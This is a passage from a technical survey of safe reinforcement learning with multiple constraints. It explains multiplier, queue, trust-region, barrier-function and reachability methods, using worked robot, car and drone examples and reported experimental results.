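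The units of a constraint also matter. Suppose the operator counts collisions per hundred runs, so the budget is 65 and going direct twice causes 80. The correct multiplier is now 0.033 minutes per unit, but the first update raises it from 0 to 15, 450 times too high. The robot then takes two detours, which cause 20 collisions per hundred runs and use 6 units of energy. The collision multiplier falls back to zero, the energy multiplier rises to 2, and the robot goes direct twice again. This cycle repeats forever. Its averages of 0.5 collisions per run and 4 units of energy meet both budgets, but every policy in it exceeds one of them, and the average time is 4.5 minutes instead of 2.5.

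If we scale one cost and its budget by k, the optimal Lagrange multiplier for that constraint is divided by k, while each update to it is multiplied by k. The multiplier therefore moves k² times as fast relative to its optimal value. When costs are in different units, a single step size may be much too large for one multiplier and much too small for another. Dividing each cost by its budget, or giving each multiplier its own step size, reduces the problem.

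### Problems that no fixed prices solve

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the correct Lagrange multipliers cannot be used to identify the correct policy. An agent moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at place 1 and at least a third at place 2, and otherwise as much time as possible at place 0. From place 0 it must move to place 1 or 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to place 0. Under the best policy, the agent chooses between its two available moves with equal probability at every step, and so spends a third of its time at each place.

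In this example, each step at place 0 earns 1, and each step at place 1 or 2 earns that place's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends as much time as it can at place 0, which is half its time. If the higher weight is above 1, the agent stays at the place with that weight forever. Neither behaviour reliably meets both requirements. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so all policies tie and the weights don't favour the best one.

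This doesn't contradict strong duality, which is about the optimal value, not the policy that achieves it. Paternain and colleagues' 2019 convergence theorem likewise bounds the value of the Lagrangian problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that an optimal policy for the constrained problem always solves the Lagrangian problem at the optimal multipliers, but other policies may solve it too. They expect this to be common, because every Lagrangian problem has a deterministic solution, whereas constrained problems often require randomness.

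One remedy is to treat the Lagrange multipliers as part of the state. During training, the agent learns a single policy that takes the multipliers as an input and acts well for any of their values. After training, the multipliers keep changing according to the usual update rule, and the agent's behaviour changes with them. If the agent has spent too little time at place 1, the multiplier for that constraint rises until the agent goes there, so the multiplier records the shortfall.

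Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability 1. The average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible gap between a single step's reward and its requirement. The theorem assumes strict feasibility and an exact solution to the Lagrangian problem for each set of Lagrange multipliers. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of behaviour, so it no longer holds if an operator freezes the multipliers.

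An ordinary primal-dual method also switches policies, but it has to relearn each one. In the three-place example, the multiplier for place 1 crossed its critical value after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept rising during this delay, which made the temporary violations larger. The agent trained with the multipliers in its state switched policies in the same rollout as the crossing.

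In another experiment, an agent moving in a square had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps each. The average share of time in each region was well above the requirement. The experiment had no separate task reward, so it doesn't show how much performance the agent would give up to meet the requirements.

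### Virtual queues

A virtual queue is a running record of how far a policy has overspent one budget. Engineers use such queues to share capacity in communication networks. There is one queue for each constraint, and after each policy it changes to

Qᵢ ← max{ 0, Qᵢ + Dᵢ(π) − dᵢ₀ }.

The method also uses a Lyapunov function, half the sum of the squared queues, ½ Σ Qᵢ². To keep it small while still pursuing the task, the agent chooses the policy that minimises

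V C(π) + Σ Qᵢ Dᵢ(π),

where V is a fixed weight on the task. Dividing by V shows that this is a multiplier method with prices λᵢ = Qᵢ/V and a step size of 1/V. The Lyapunov function adds a simple way to prove what the method achieves.

Write xᵢ for the overspend of the chosen policy. Expanding the square shows that one update raises the Lyapunov function by at most Σ Qᵢxᵢ + B, where B is half the sum of the largest possible values of xᵢ². A policy that is optimal within the budgets has no positive overspend, and the chosen policy does at least as well on the quantity that the agent minimises. Therefore

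V C(chosen) + increase in the Lyapunov function ≤ V C(optimal) + B.

If the queues start empty, summing over many updates shows that the average task cost is at most B/V above the optimum. The average overspend on cost i over K updates is at most Qᵢ/K. If some policy keeps every cost at least ζ below its budget, the same comparison shows that the Lyapunov function falls whenever the queues are large enough. The queues therefore stay bounded at about V/ζ, and the average overspend tends to zero as K grows.

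The choice of V trades task performance against early violations. With V = 1, the robot's first 23 policies exceed the collision budget. With V = 10, the bound on lost task performance is ten times smaller, but the robot runs 223 policies over the budget before it changes its behaviour.

The queue Lyapunov function is a single number that combines all the constraints and depends only on past overspending. It needs no baseline and, unlike the Lyapunov function of Chow and colleagues, does not limit the harm still to come at each state. With exact values, Chow and colleagues' method keeps every policy within its budgets, while the queue method controls only the average over many policies.

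Yu and colleagues use a related method, keeping a running total within a single endless run. To this total they apply a Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. At each step, the reward changes by the difference between the function's values before and after. When these differences are added up, only the first and last values remain.

### Recomputing the prices at every update

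Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), doesn't carry prices from one update to the next. It approximates the task cost and every safety cost by linear functions of the network's parameters. With m constraints, it looks for the change Δ in the parameters that solves

minimise g · Δ subject to Dᵢ(π) − dᵢ₀ + bᵢ · Δ ≤ 0 for every i, and ½ Δ · HΔ ≤ δ.

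Here g is the gradient of the task cost, bᵢ is the gradient of safety cost i, and the matrix H measures how strongly each parameter change alters the policy's behaviour. The last condition is the trust region, which keeps the update small enough for the linear approximations to be useful. Each budget adds one inequality, as in the averaged Lyapunov limits.

The solution, which *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) gives for several constraints per agent, has the form

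Δ = −(1/ν) H⁻¹ ( g + Σ vᵢ bᵢ ).

The vᵢ weight the constraints against the reward, and ν determines the length of the step. The algorithm has to find only m + 1 numbers, however many parameters the network has. Because it recalculates the weights at each step, they can't build up while the policy exceeds a budget for a long time. With a large enough trust region, the robot could move straight to the best policy instead of oscillating around it.

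CPO meets the budgets only as far as its approximations are accurate. Yang and colleagues object that CPO has no theoretical analysis of the error from linearizing the constraints, and that inverting H takes a lot of computation for large networks. Their method first updates the policy to improve task performance, then projects it back towards the safe set, using only gradients.

If the current policy is far over budget, no change inside the trust region may satisfy the constraints. The method then takes a recovery step, which ignores the task and reduces the violated cost. For one constraint the step is

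Δ = −√( 2δ / (b · H⁻¹b) ) H⁻¹b,

which the algorithm shortens if necessary. This formula has no direct extension to several constraints. The fastest way to reduce one cost may raise another, and sometimes no step can reduce all the violated costs. With budgets of 0.4 and 4, for example, a robot that makes between 0.67 and 1 direct passages on average exceeds both budgets, and any change that reduces its collisions increases its energy use.

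Recovery steps can be essential even with one cost. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) describes a method with a similar step and reports a test without it, in a task where a simulated agent circles inside a safe region. Without recovery, the agent earned more reward, but its cost reached 15, well over the limit. With recovery, the method met its limit in all five test environments.

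### Reducing one violated cost at a time

*CRPO* (2020) uses a simpler rule without Lagrange multipliers. If every cost is within its budget plus a small tolerance, the algorithm takes a step to improve task performance. Otherwise, it picks one violated cost and takes a step to reduce it. Extra constraints add almost no computation to an update, because each step uses a single gradient.

This rule can escape the stall described earlier, in which a robot that starts with a detour and then a direct passage never gets below 4 minutes. Suppose that each task step raises p₁ by 0.2 and p₂ by 0.05, in proportion to the minutes saved, and each step to reduce collisions lowers both by 0.15. With budgets of 0.65 and 4, the robot gradually moves its direct passages to corridor 1, because the task steps raise p₁ more than p₂ and the safety steps lower both equally. After 14 updates it enters a cycle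 of four policies close to the best policy, which takes 2.5 minutes. Six of those 14 policies exceed the collision budget, and one of the four in the cycle exceeds it by 0.015 collisions.

With two opposing budgets, the step size must also be small enough not to jump over the narrow range that satisfies both. Here, that range is from 1 to 1.5 for q, the expected number of direct passages. If each safety step changed both probabilities by 0.35, the robot could go from q = 1.6 to q = 0.9, exceed its energy budget, and then jump back to 1.6, never taking another task step. Task steps also stop, whatever the step size, if no policy can meet both budgets and the tolerance doesn't cover the difference, because every policy then has a violated cost to reduce.

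### A barrier for each cost

Interior-point policy optimization, from *IPO* (2019), takes the standard objective of the PPO algorithm and adds one logarithmic term for each cost:

(1/t) log( dᵢ₀ − Dᵢ(π) ).

As in LBPO, the barrier weights a cost more heavily as that cost approaches its limit. Here the weight is 1/(t × slackᵢ), where slackᵢ is the unused part of the whole budget rather than of an allowance at a state.

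The barrier keeps the best policy slightly inside the limits. When the objective and costs are linear in the occupancy measure, the exact solution with m barriers is at most m/t worse than the true optimum, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of budgets. For the robot with budgets of 0.65 and 4, the time with barriers is about 2.55 minutes at t = 20 and 2.52 at t = 50, compared with an optimum of 2.5.

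A larger t therefore improves performance, but *CSPO* (2026) notes that it also makes the gradients steeper near the boundary. A larger t also leaves less room for error. The robot is 0.014 collisions under budget with t = 20 but only 0.006 under with t = 50, so underestimating the collisions by 0.01 would put only the t = 50 policy over budget.

Like LBPO, the method needs an initial policy that strictly meets all the budgets, and one bad update can leave it without a usable objective. CPO and CRPO can start from an unsafe policy and try to repair it.

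### Redundant and conflicting constraints

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens when a multiplier method combines several safety gradients. They compare gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For a given policy, two constraints are

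- redundant if the similarity of their gradients is at least a threshold κ,
- conflicting if it is at most −σ,
- independent if it lies within a small distance η of zero.

In the driving example, staying in lane and avoiding a collision require the same change of course, so these constraints are redundant, but a minimum speed conflicts with staying in lane. The labels "redundant" and "conflicting" depend on the current policy and don't show whether the budgets can all be met. For example, the robot's collision and energy gradients always have a similarity of −1, yet many policies meet budgets of 0.65 and 4.

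Yao and colleagues acknowledge that summing all the gradients should in principle lead to the optimal policy, but they argue that it causes problems while the agent is still exploring. If constraints are redundant, the same danger contributes to the sum several times, which makes the agent too cautious. If constraints conflict, they can trap the agent near its initial behaviour, because any attempt to leave triggers a strong gradient that pushes it back.

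Their method, gradient shaping, changes which safety gradient the agent uses at each update:

1. Put the constraints in random order and start a set containing only the first.
2. Go through the others, adding each one whose similarity with every member of the set lies between −σ and κ.
3. Pick one constraint from the set at random.
4. Use its gradient, multiplied by its price λᵢ and by the fraction of all constraints that are in the set.

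The order changes each time, so a constraint that the algorithm skips at one update can enter the set at the next. The method has to compare every pair of gradients, so three constraints require 3 comparisons and ten require 45. Yao and colleagues call this extra computation a limitation.

The last step also weakens the total safety gradient. Suppose two constraints have identical gradients and Lagrange multipliers. Adding their gradients gives twice a single gradient, whereas gradient shaping keeps one and halves it, leaving a quarter of the sum. With three constraints that all exclude each other, the average safety gradient is a ninth of the sum. The multipliers can rise to compensate, but some of the gain in reward may come from the weaker safety gradient instead of from the selection of constraints.

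The convergence theorem bounds the average squared size of the safety gradient. One term in the bound grows with the number of constraints removed and doesn't shrink with longer training, so the method may settle near a solution instead of at one. Yao and colleagues regard the noise from removing constraints as useful for escaping poor policies. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the budgets.

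### Results with two and three costs

Yao and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In the circle task, a ball, a car or a drone earned reward for following a circular path, and in the goal task, a point-shaped robot or a car had to reach a target. The first cost penalized crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle, and the second penalized moving too fast. These two costs are often redundant. Harder versions added a third cost for moving too slowly, which tends to conflict with the speed limit.

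"Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning" compares gradient shaping with three other ways of combining the constraint gradients: adding them all with equal weight, using one at random, and using only the one for the constraint with the largest violation. The random method is adapted from CRPO. Unlike CRPO, it keeps the multipliers and may pick a cost that is already within its budget, so its results don't show how the original algorithm would perform.

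The table gives the reward, then the worst cost as a multiple of its budget. Each figure averages the results for four base algorithms, calculated from the separate results because some averages printed in the paper don't match them.

| Circle task | Gradient shaping | Equal weights | One at random | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2 costs | 250; 1.10 | 238; 1.03 | 279; 2.21 | 251; 1.16 |
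| Car, 2 costs | 217; 1.11 | 142; 2.05 | 221; 1.76 | 157; 1.01 |
| Drone, 2 costs | 367; 0.92 | 230; 0.84 | 425; 2.21 | 242; 0.84 |
| Ball, 3 costs | 293; 0.77 | 164; 1.68 | 696; 2.92 | 99; 1.81 |
| Car, 3 costs | 197; 0.72 | 22; 2.94 | 213; 1.46 | 5; 2.73 |

With the third cost, performance fell most for the methods that used equal weights or the largest violation. The car earned almost no reward under either method and still exceeded a budget by a wide margin. Gradient shaping kept most of the car's reward and brought its worst cost below the limit on average. The random method usually earned the most reward, but mainly by breaking the constraints.

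Gradient shaping didn't always produce a safe policy. In the 20 combinations of task and base algorithm behind the table, its average worst cost was within the limit 11 times, compared with 7 for equal weights, 6 for the largest-violation method and 3 for the random method. When it exceeded the limit, the excess was usually small. In the goal task, which used only one base algorithm, the car's reward under gradient shaping fell from 30.6 with two costs to 2.2 with three, although its worst cost was 0.98.

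The worst cost shows whether a policy met all its budgets but not which budget it exceeded. A ratio of 1.8 could come from a robot that hits obstacles or one that moves too slowly, and an operator would treat these differently. The rule based on the largest violation compares excesses in their original units. That is reasonable in these tests, where every cost counts steps, but it would not be if one cost measured collisions and another measured energy.

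Yao and colleagues also increased the number of constraints in the ball's circle task, and gradient shaping performed consistently as they did. The equal-weights and largest-violation methods struggled to learn safe policies, and the random method learned rewarding but unsafe ones. However, the new constraints were variations on the existing ones, with similar speed thresholds and boundary positions, so the experiment mainly tests whether a method can cope with redundant constraints, not whether it can satisfy many different kinds.

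### Zero violation while learning

A more cautious approach mixes each new policy with one already known to be safe. Li and colleagues use it in their October 2026 work on agents with several task objectives and any number of safety limits. Their algorithm assumes a finite environment and a known policy that strictly meets every budget. It estimates the environment's transition probabilities and costs from experience.

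At each round, the algorithm finds a promising candidate policy and calculates Uᵢ, a cautious upper bound on each of its costs. If Sᵢ is the known policy's cost, the agent uses the known policy with probability

ψ = the largest value over i of ( Uᵢ − dᵢ₀ ) / ( Uᵢ − Sᵢ ),

or zero if no bound exceeds its budget. It makes this choice once, at the start of a run. The average of the two policies then meets every budget, because the algorithm sets ψ according to the cost that needs the most correction.

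Suppose the robot's budgets are 0.65 expected collisions and 4 units of energy, and its known policy has 0.575 expected collisions and uses 3.5 units. The candidate is the best policy and has exactly 0.65 expected collisions, but because data is limited, the upper bound on its collisions is 0.725. To stay within the collision budget under that bound, the robot has to use the known policy in half of its runs. If only the collision budget applied, the known policy could take two detours, with 0.2 expected collisions, and the robot would need it in just 14 per cent of runs. The energy budget rules out that safer policy, so learning is slower even though the candidate uses less energy than allowed.

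Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's expected cost stays within every budget throughout training. This expectation is taken before the agent randomly chooses between a candidate policy and the known policy. A candidate whose true cost is over budget can therefore still control some complete runs, as long as the known policy offsets the excess on average.

The loss in task performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. In the bound on this loss, the number of constraints appears only inside logarithms, but the known policy's tightest margin appears as 1/margin². For the robot, with costs scaled to at most 1 per step, this last factor is about 3 with the collision budget alone and 128 with both budgets, even with the best possible known policy.

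The algorithm returns a single policy by averaging the occupancy measures of all the policies it ran, a step called primal averaging. Each budget is a linear limit on the occupancy measure, so an average of safe policies is also safe. Averaging would also fix the robot that alternates between two direct passages and a direct passage followed by a detour. The averaged policy goes direct in corridor 1 and chooses between the direct passage and the detour with equal probability in corridor 2, which is the best policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this is difficult with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of several networks doesn't average their behaviour, and storing every network is impractical.

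Li and colleagues also relax the assumption of a known policy. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its costs, it first runs that policy until it has measured the margins, and the guarantee of zero violation remains. If it has no safe policy, it has to search for one and may exceed the budgets meanwhile. The total violation then stays below a constant that doesn't grow with the length of training. With n budgets and runs of H steps, the length of this search is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

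( H⁴ |S|² |A| + nH² ) / ζ²,

where ζ is again the largest margin that any policy leaves in all the budgets. For the robot, adding the energy budget to the collision budget of 0.65 makes this bound about 40 times larger. These results are theoretical, and Li and colleagues ran no experiments.

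## What changes when a limit must hold at every moment?

A budget holds only on average, so a policy can meet it and still cause harm in many of its runs. To prevent harms such as crashes, a designer may want a rule that the agent must obey in every state it visits. For example, two drones might have to stay at least half a metre apart at all times.

A limit that must hold at every moment is equivalent to a budget of zero. Suppose the agent incurs a positive safety cost in every state that violates the limit and none elsewhere. The expected total cost is then zero only if the agent has no chance of ever violating the limit. Ganai, Gong and colleagues prove this for discounted totals in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

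Rules that must hold at every moment can be merged into one constraint without weakening any of them, unlike limits with positive budgets. A sum of non-negative costs is zero only if each cost is zero, so a budget of zero on the sum enforces every rule.

A budget of zero also means that Slater's condition always fails, because no policy can have a total cost below zero. The multiplier can never fall, because it is updated by the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, which is never negative. When Ganai and colleagues ran a Lagrangian method with a budget of zero, the agent broke few rules but earned almost no reward. They attribute this to the multiplier quickly growing too large.

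When a limit must hold at every moment, every allowance in the Lyapunov method is zero, so the agent has no slack to divide badly between states. From a state where the baseline never breaks a rule, the new policy may take any action that breaks no rule and can only lead to other such states. The agent therefore can't leave the region where the baseline is safe, even if another policy would be safe elsewhere.

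### States from which every rule can be kept

We can call a state persistently safe if some policy that starts there never breaks a rule. In a finite environment with known transition probabilities, a planner can find all such states by elimination:

1. Remove every state that breaks a rule.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

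Each round removes at least one state, so a 25-by-25 grid needs at most 625 rounds. Once the planner has computed the set of remaining states, limits at each state no longer exclude good policies, because the agent may take any action that is certain to keep it inside the set. Extra rules only add to the states removed at the start. Anytime limits on accumulated costs can be NP-hard to satisfy. They become rules of this kind only if the state includes the running totals, which can make the number of states enormous.

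The persistently safe set for several rules can be smaller than the overlap of the sets for each rule alone. Suppose a car drives at v metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The first rule is to avoid the obstacle, and the second is to stay in the lane. The car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, which stops it in v²/16 metres, or swerve into the next lane, which takes one second and therefore v metres. It can't do both at once. The table shows the shortest distance from which the car can keep the rules.

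| Speed (m/s) | First rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.25 m, by braking | 6.25 m, by braking |
| 20 | 20 m, by swerving | 25 m, by braking |
| 30 | 30 m, by swerving | 56.25 m, by braking |

At 20 metres per second and 22 metres from the obstacle, the car can obey the collision rule by swerving out of its lane, or the lane rule by staying in its lane and crashing. This state is persistently safe for each rule alone but not for both together. Below 16 metres per second, the car can stop in less distance than it needs to swerve, so the lane rule makes no difference.

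Suppose a third rule forbids the car from slowing down, because a lorry is close behind. The car can keep any two of the three rules, but if it tries to keep all three it will hit the obstacle, however far away it starts. A designer therefore has to combine the rules before looking for the persistently safe set. If the designer instead finds a set for each rule, the overlap of those sets can include states from which a violation is unavoidable.

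### Barriers and progress towards a target

An agent with continuous states can't check them one by one. Control engineers often use a control barrier function instead, which measures how far a state is from breaking a rule. Its value h(x) is at least zero in states that obey the rule and negative in states that break it. The agent must choose an action whose next state x′ satisfies

h(x′) ≥ (1 − η) h(x), with η between 0 and 1.

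The margin can therefore shrink by at most the fraction η at each step, and never falls below zero. With η = 0.2, a robot 10 metres from a wall may move up to 2 metres closer in one step, but at 1 metre it may move only 0.2 metres closer. For h to count as a control barrier function, every state that obeys the rule must have an action that satisfies the inequality.

Control engineers also use a control Lyapunov function to make an agent approach a target. This function, L(x), is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it must fall by at least the fraction β at each step:

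L(x′) ≤ (1 − β) L(x).

This use of Lyapunov functions is closer to Perkins and Barto's than to that of Chow and colleagues, whose L bounds future harm.

The two inequalities can conflict. Suppose a robot faces a wall 10 metres ahead, with its target 12 metres ahead, behind the wall. Let h be the distance to the wall, L the distance to the target, and β = 0.1. After the robot has moved x metres, the barrier condition allows a step of at most 0.2(10 − x), and the Lyapunov condition requires a step of at least 0.1(12 − x). These limits are equal at x = 8, and beyond that point no step satisfies both. At x = 9, for example, the robot may move at most 0.2 metres but must move at least 0.3. There may be a path around the wall, but if it first leads away from the target, it violates the Lyapunov condition.

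Both inequalities involve the next state, so the agent needs a model to predict it. If the model can overestimate the margin h by up to e at each step, h can fall as low as −e/η, even if the agent keeps correcting its course. With η = 0.2 and an error of 1 centimetre per step, the robot could end up 5 centimetres past its limit.

### Backup controllers

*Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) trains a policy with both barrier and Lyapunov functions. The method, BLAC, uses one barrier function for each safety rule, and its Lyapunov function L is a critic that estimates the agent's future distance from the target. BLAC checks the inequalities on a sample of past states and penalises only shortfalls, so a large margin in one state can't compensate for a violation in another. The penalty follows the augmented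 Lagrangian method, which combines a multiplier with a squared term whose weight keeps growing.

Zhao and colleagues describe two situations in which the inequalities clash. An obstacle may block the way to the target, so that the agent gets stuck beside it, or the target itself may move into a dangerous area. In either case, a backup controller takes over and gives priority to safety. It changes a default action as little as possible, subject to

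h_i(x′) ≥ (1 − η) h_i(x) − εᵢ for every rule i.

Progress towards the target becomes part of the objective instead of a constraint. The slack variables εᵢ ensure that a solution exists even when two barriers conflict, and the objective includes a penalty proportional to each εᵢ². However, a squared penalty allows small violations even when the barriers are compatible. For example, if the default speed is 2 and the limit is 0.5, minimising ½(a − 2)² + 100ε² subject to a ≤ 0.5 + ε gives a speed of about 0.507.

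BLAC was tested on two simulated tasks. In the first, a unicycle had to reach a destination without hitting obstacles. If it got stuck, the backup controller took over, starting from the largest permitted control signal to encourage exploration. The learned policy resumed control once the unicycle had moved well away or a time limit had passed.

In the second task, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars driving in a line. It had to stay between 9 and 10 units behind the third car and keep a minimum distance from both neighbours. The fourth car's two gaps add up to the distance between the third and fifth cars. If the minimum gap is 2.5 units, the car can't stay in its target range safely when that distance is below 11.5, and it can't keep both minimum gaps at all when the distance is below 5.

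Over ten random seeds, BLAC earned more reward and violated constraints far less often than CPO, two Lagrangian methods and a method with only a Lyapunov condition. In the car task, its violations soon fell to zero. But BLAC requires a known approximate model of the machine, in which the next state depends linearly on the control signal. It learns only the error in this model, and the designer must supply the barrier functions.

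### Learning the model and the barrier

Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025) remove the need for a known model in *NLBAC*. They learn the machine's motion with a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that predicts how quickly the state is changing. A numerical solver uses these rates to calculate the next state. The method limits the build-up of errors by predicting only as many steps ahead as the barrier functions require, between one and three in their tasks.

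NLBAC's backup controller is a second learned policy that takes over when the agent has been stuck for some time. It has to satisfy the barrier conditions but not the Lyapunov condition, and it chooses actions after which the main policy is expected to do well. Unlike BLAC's optimisation problem, it can handle barriers of any shape, but it is not guaranteed to find a safe action when two barriers conflict.

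If the designer has no barrier functions, NLBAC learns one. The agent receives a penalty in every state that breaks a rule and zero elsewhere, and H(x) is the expected discounted total of these penalties. H(x) is zero only in the safe region, where the current policy is persistently safe. At each update, the new policy may only take actions in this region that keep the agent inside it, which is the same restriction as the Lyapunov condition with no slack. From other states, the new policy can enter the safe region, which makes the region grow.

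Zhao and colleagues prove that the region eventually includes every persistently safe state. Their proof assumes deterministic dynamics, an initial policy that is safe in at least one state, and an update that searches all possible policies exactly. In practice, each update makes small changes to a neural network, so Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may find only part of the region and a locally optimal policy.

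With a learned barrier, the agent provably comes to avoid the states where progress and safety clash. If the policy sometimes chooses progress there, it violates a safety constraint, which makes H negative in those states. Later policies then treat those states as unsafe and avoid them, so NLBAC doesn't use a backup controller when the barrier is learned. The proof assumes that after every update, the policy still has some probability of choosing progress over safety in those states.

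The experiments used four simulated tasks: the unicycle, the five cars and two flying tasks. In the first flying task, a quadcopter had to reach its destination while avoiding obstacles, staying within a range of heights and remaining near a safety pilot. In the second, a quadrotor had to avoid an obstacle and stay inside a permitted area. The table gives the average reward and then the average safety cost over the last 50 episodes. SAC-RCBF is an earlier method that corrects actions using barrier functions and a known approximate model.

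| Task | NLBAC, given barriers | NLBAC, learned barrier | SAC-RCBF | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 693; 0.00 | 664; 0.51 | 490; 0.00 | 221; 4.99 |
| Five cars | 185; 0.00 | – | 155; 0.00 | 2; 63.21 |
| Quadcopter | 1,498; 0.66 | 1,499; 0.28 | 82; 4.54 | −1,287; 921,073 |
| Quadrotor | – | 259; 0.09 | – | 239; 207.69 |

CPO's cost in the quadcopter task was enormous because the aircraft flew far from its target and the penalties depended on its position. Each method trained for only 200 episodes in the first three tasks and 1,100 in the last. Model-free methods usually need more data than this, so the comparison mainly tests how quickly each method learns. The researchers didn't test BLAC or NLBAC with given barriers but without the backup controller, so it isn't clear how much that controller contributed.

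In the quadrotor task, a single learned barrier covered both rules. The penalty was 1 for being outside the permitted area and 10 for hitting the obstacle. These weights don't matter if the agent can follow both rules, because the total penalty is then zero. When it can't, one collision counts as much as ten steps outside the area.

### Estimating the chance of a violation

Reachability analysis finds the states from which a system can stay out of a dangerous region, or enter a desired one. For a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment, let V(x) be the worst violation on the path from x, which satisfies

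V(x) = max{ h(x), V(x′) },

where h(x) is now the size of the violation at x, and zero if there is none. If V(x) is zero, the policy never breaks a rule from that state. Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) maximises reward where V can be kept at zero and otherwise minimises V.

Ganai and colleagues object that minimising the worst violation gives an agent no reason to stop breaking a rule, because a thousand small violations count the same as one. Their example is a point whose position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. Its acceleration can't exceed 0.5, so at velocity v it needs a distance of v² to stop. At position 3 and velocity 2, the point hasn't broken a rule but can't stop in time. From a state like this, where a violation was already unavoidable, the RCRL agent never returned to a persistently safe state.

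Their own method, RESPO, minimises the expected total of future violations in such states, and its agent did return. RESPO also estimates p(x), the probability that even the safest policy will break a rule after starting from x. If C is the future task cost and D the future safety cost, the policy minimises

(1 − p)(C + λD) + pD.

The objective is an ordinary Lagrangian where the agent can be persistently safe (p = 0) and includes only safety where a violation is certain (p = 1).

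To handle several rules, RESPO nests these objectives. In Ganai and colleagues' experiment, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. The most important rule was not to hit the walls, and the second was to stay more than 0.5 metres apart. A soft constraint asked them to stay within 0.8 metres of each other for communication, with a budget on the total violation. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the two rules and s for the soft constraint, the objective is

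(1 − p₁)[ (1 − p₂)( C + λₛ(Dₛ − dₛ₀) + λ₂D₂ ) + p₂D₂ + λ₁D₁ ] + p₁D₁.

If a wall collision is unavoidable, the policy minimises only D₁. If the drones can avoid the walls but cannot avoid getting too close, the policy stops pursuing the task and enforcing the soft constraint, and instead minimises D₂ + λ₁D₁.

The RESPO drones reached their goals without hitting a wall. They broke the second rule for a while as the upper drone made way for the lower one, and exceeded the soft limit while one drone waited for the other. With three other methods, including RCRL and a Lagrangian version of PPO, the drones hit the wall. This evidence for the nested objective comes from plots of flight paths in a single task, without violation counts. The plots also don't show whether breaking the second rule was necessary, because the researchers did not calculate whether any flight path could keep both rules.

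RESPO's other experiments each used a single safety cost. In a task with moving obstacles and buttons to press, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. In a running task, RESPO had no violations and earned the most reward of the constrained methods.

### One risk signal for all the rules

*Feasible Policy Iteration* (Yujie Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a constraint decay function, which is γᴺ if the current policy first breaks a rule after N steps and zero if it never does. With γ = 0.9, a violation five steps away gives 0.59. The method improves task performance in the region where the function is zero and reduces risk elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues caution that a network's errors can place states in the wrong region.

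Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, place such measures in a common framework. They define a feasibility function F(x), which is at most zero exactly when the policy, starting from x, will always obey the rule. F must also satisfy a one-step recursion, which lets an agent learn it like an ordinary critic. Examples include the decay function, the worst future violation and the discounted total of violations.

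The May 2026 paper, from Tsinghua University, uses a network to give each state its own multiplier. With a single multiplier, a policy can be too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. But a network that raises the multiplier in one state may also raise it in neighbouring states, which makes oscillation worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a squared penalty with weight ρ and train the network towards the target

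max{ 0, λ(x) + ρF(x) }.

If F is a discounted total of violations, it is never negative, so the target can only rise. The target can fall again if F is instead the largest future value of a constraint function that is negative in safe states. Under standard assumptions, the multipliers provably converge, and any policy the method converges to is optimal and obeys the rule. In experiments, the method improved both safety and reward over earlier methods.

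The formulation has one constraint function, h(x), which must be at most zero. To enforce several rules, a designer can set h(x) to the largest of the rules' constraint functions, which is at most zero only when all the rules hold. The multiplier then indicates how dangerous a state is but not which rule the agent is likely to break.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, start with m constraint functions. Let gᵢ⁺(x) be the size of the violation of rule i, or zero if the state obeys it. They merge these into

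H(x) = (1/ϑ) [ ln( 1 + Σ exp(ϑ gᵢ⁺(x)) ) − ln(m + 1) ],

which is zero only if the state obeys every rule. A larger ϑ gives more weight to the worst violation. They then convert H into a number s(x) between 0 and 1 and define the long-term risk as

F(x) = s(x) + γ (1 − s(x)) E[ F(x′) ].

F is zero exactly when the policy is persistently safe from x.

Adding rules weakens this signal even if the agent obeys them. With ϑ = 1, breaking one rule by 1 unit gives H = 0.62 if it is the only rule, but 0.15 if the agent obeys nine others. With ϑ = 10, the values are 0.93 and 0.76. A designer with many rules therefore needs a larger ϑ to keep the signal strong when the agent breaks only one.

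Their method, cone-constrained policy optimization (CCPO), compares the direction of change in the policy's parameters that improves task performance fastest with the direction that reduces F fastest. If the two conflict, CCPO removes from each the part that works against the other, then adds the results with positive weights.

Suppose the task direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (−1, 1). Removing the part of each that conflicts with the other gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). CCPO weights these by 0.59 and 0.41, so the update is about (0.29, 0.71). A small enough step in this direction improves both task performance and safety. If the original directions are almost exactly opposite, the corrected ones are close to zero, so CCPO uses the safety direction alone.

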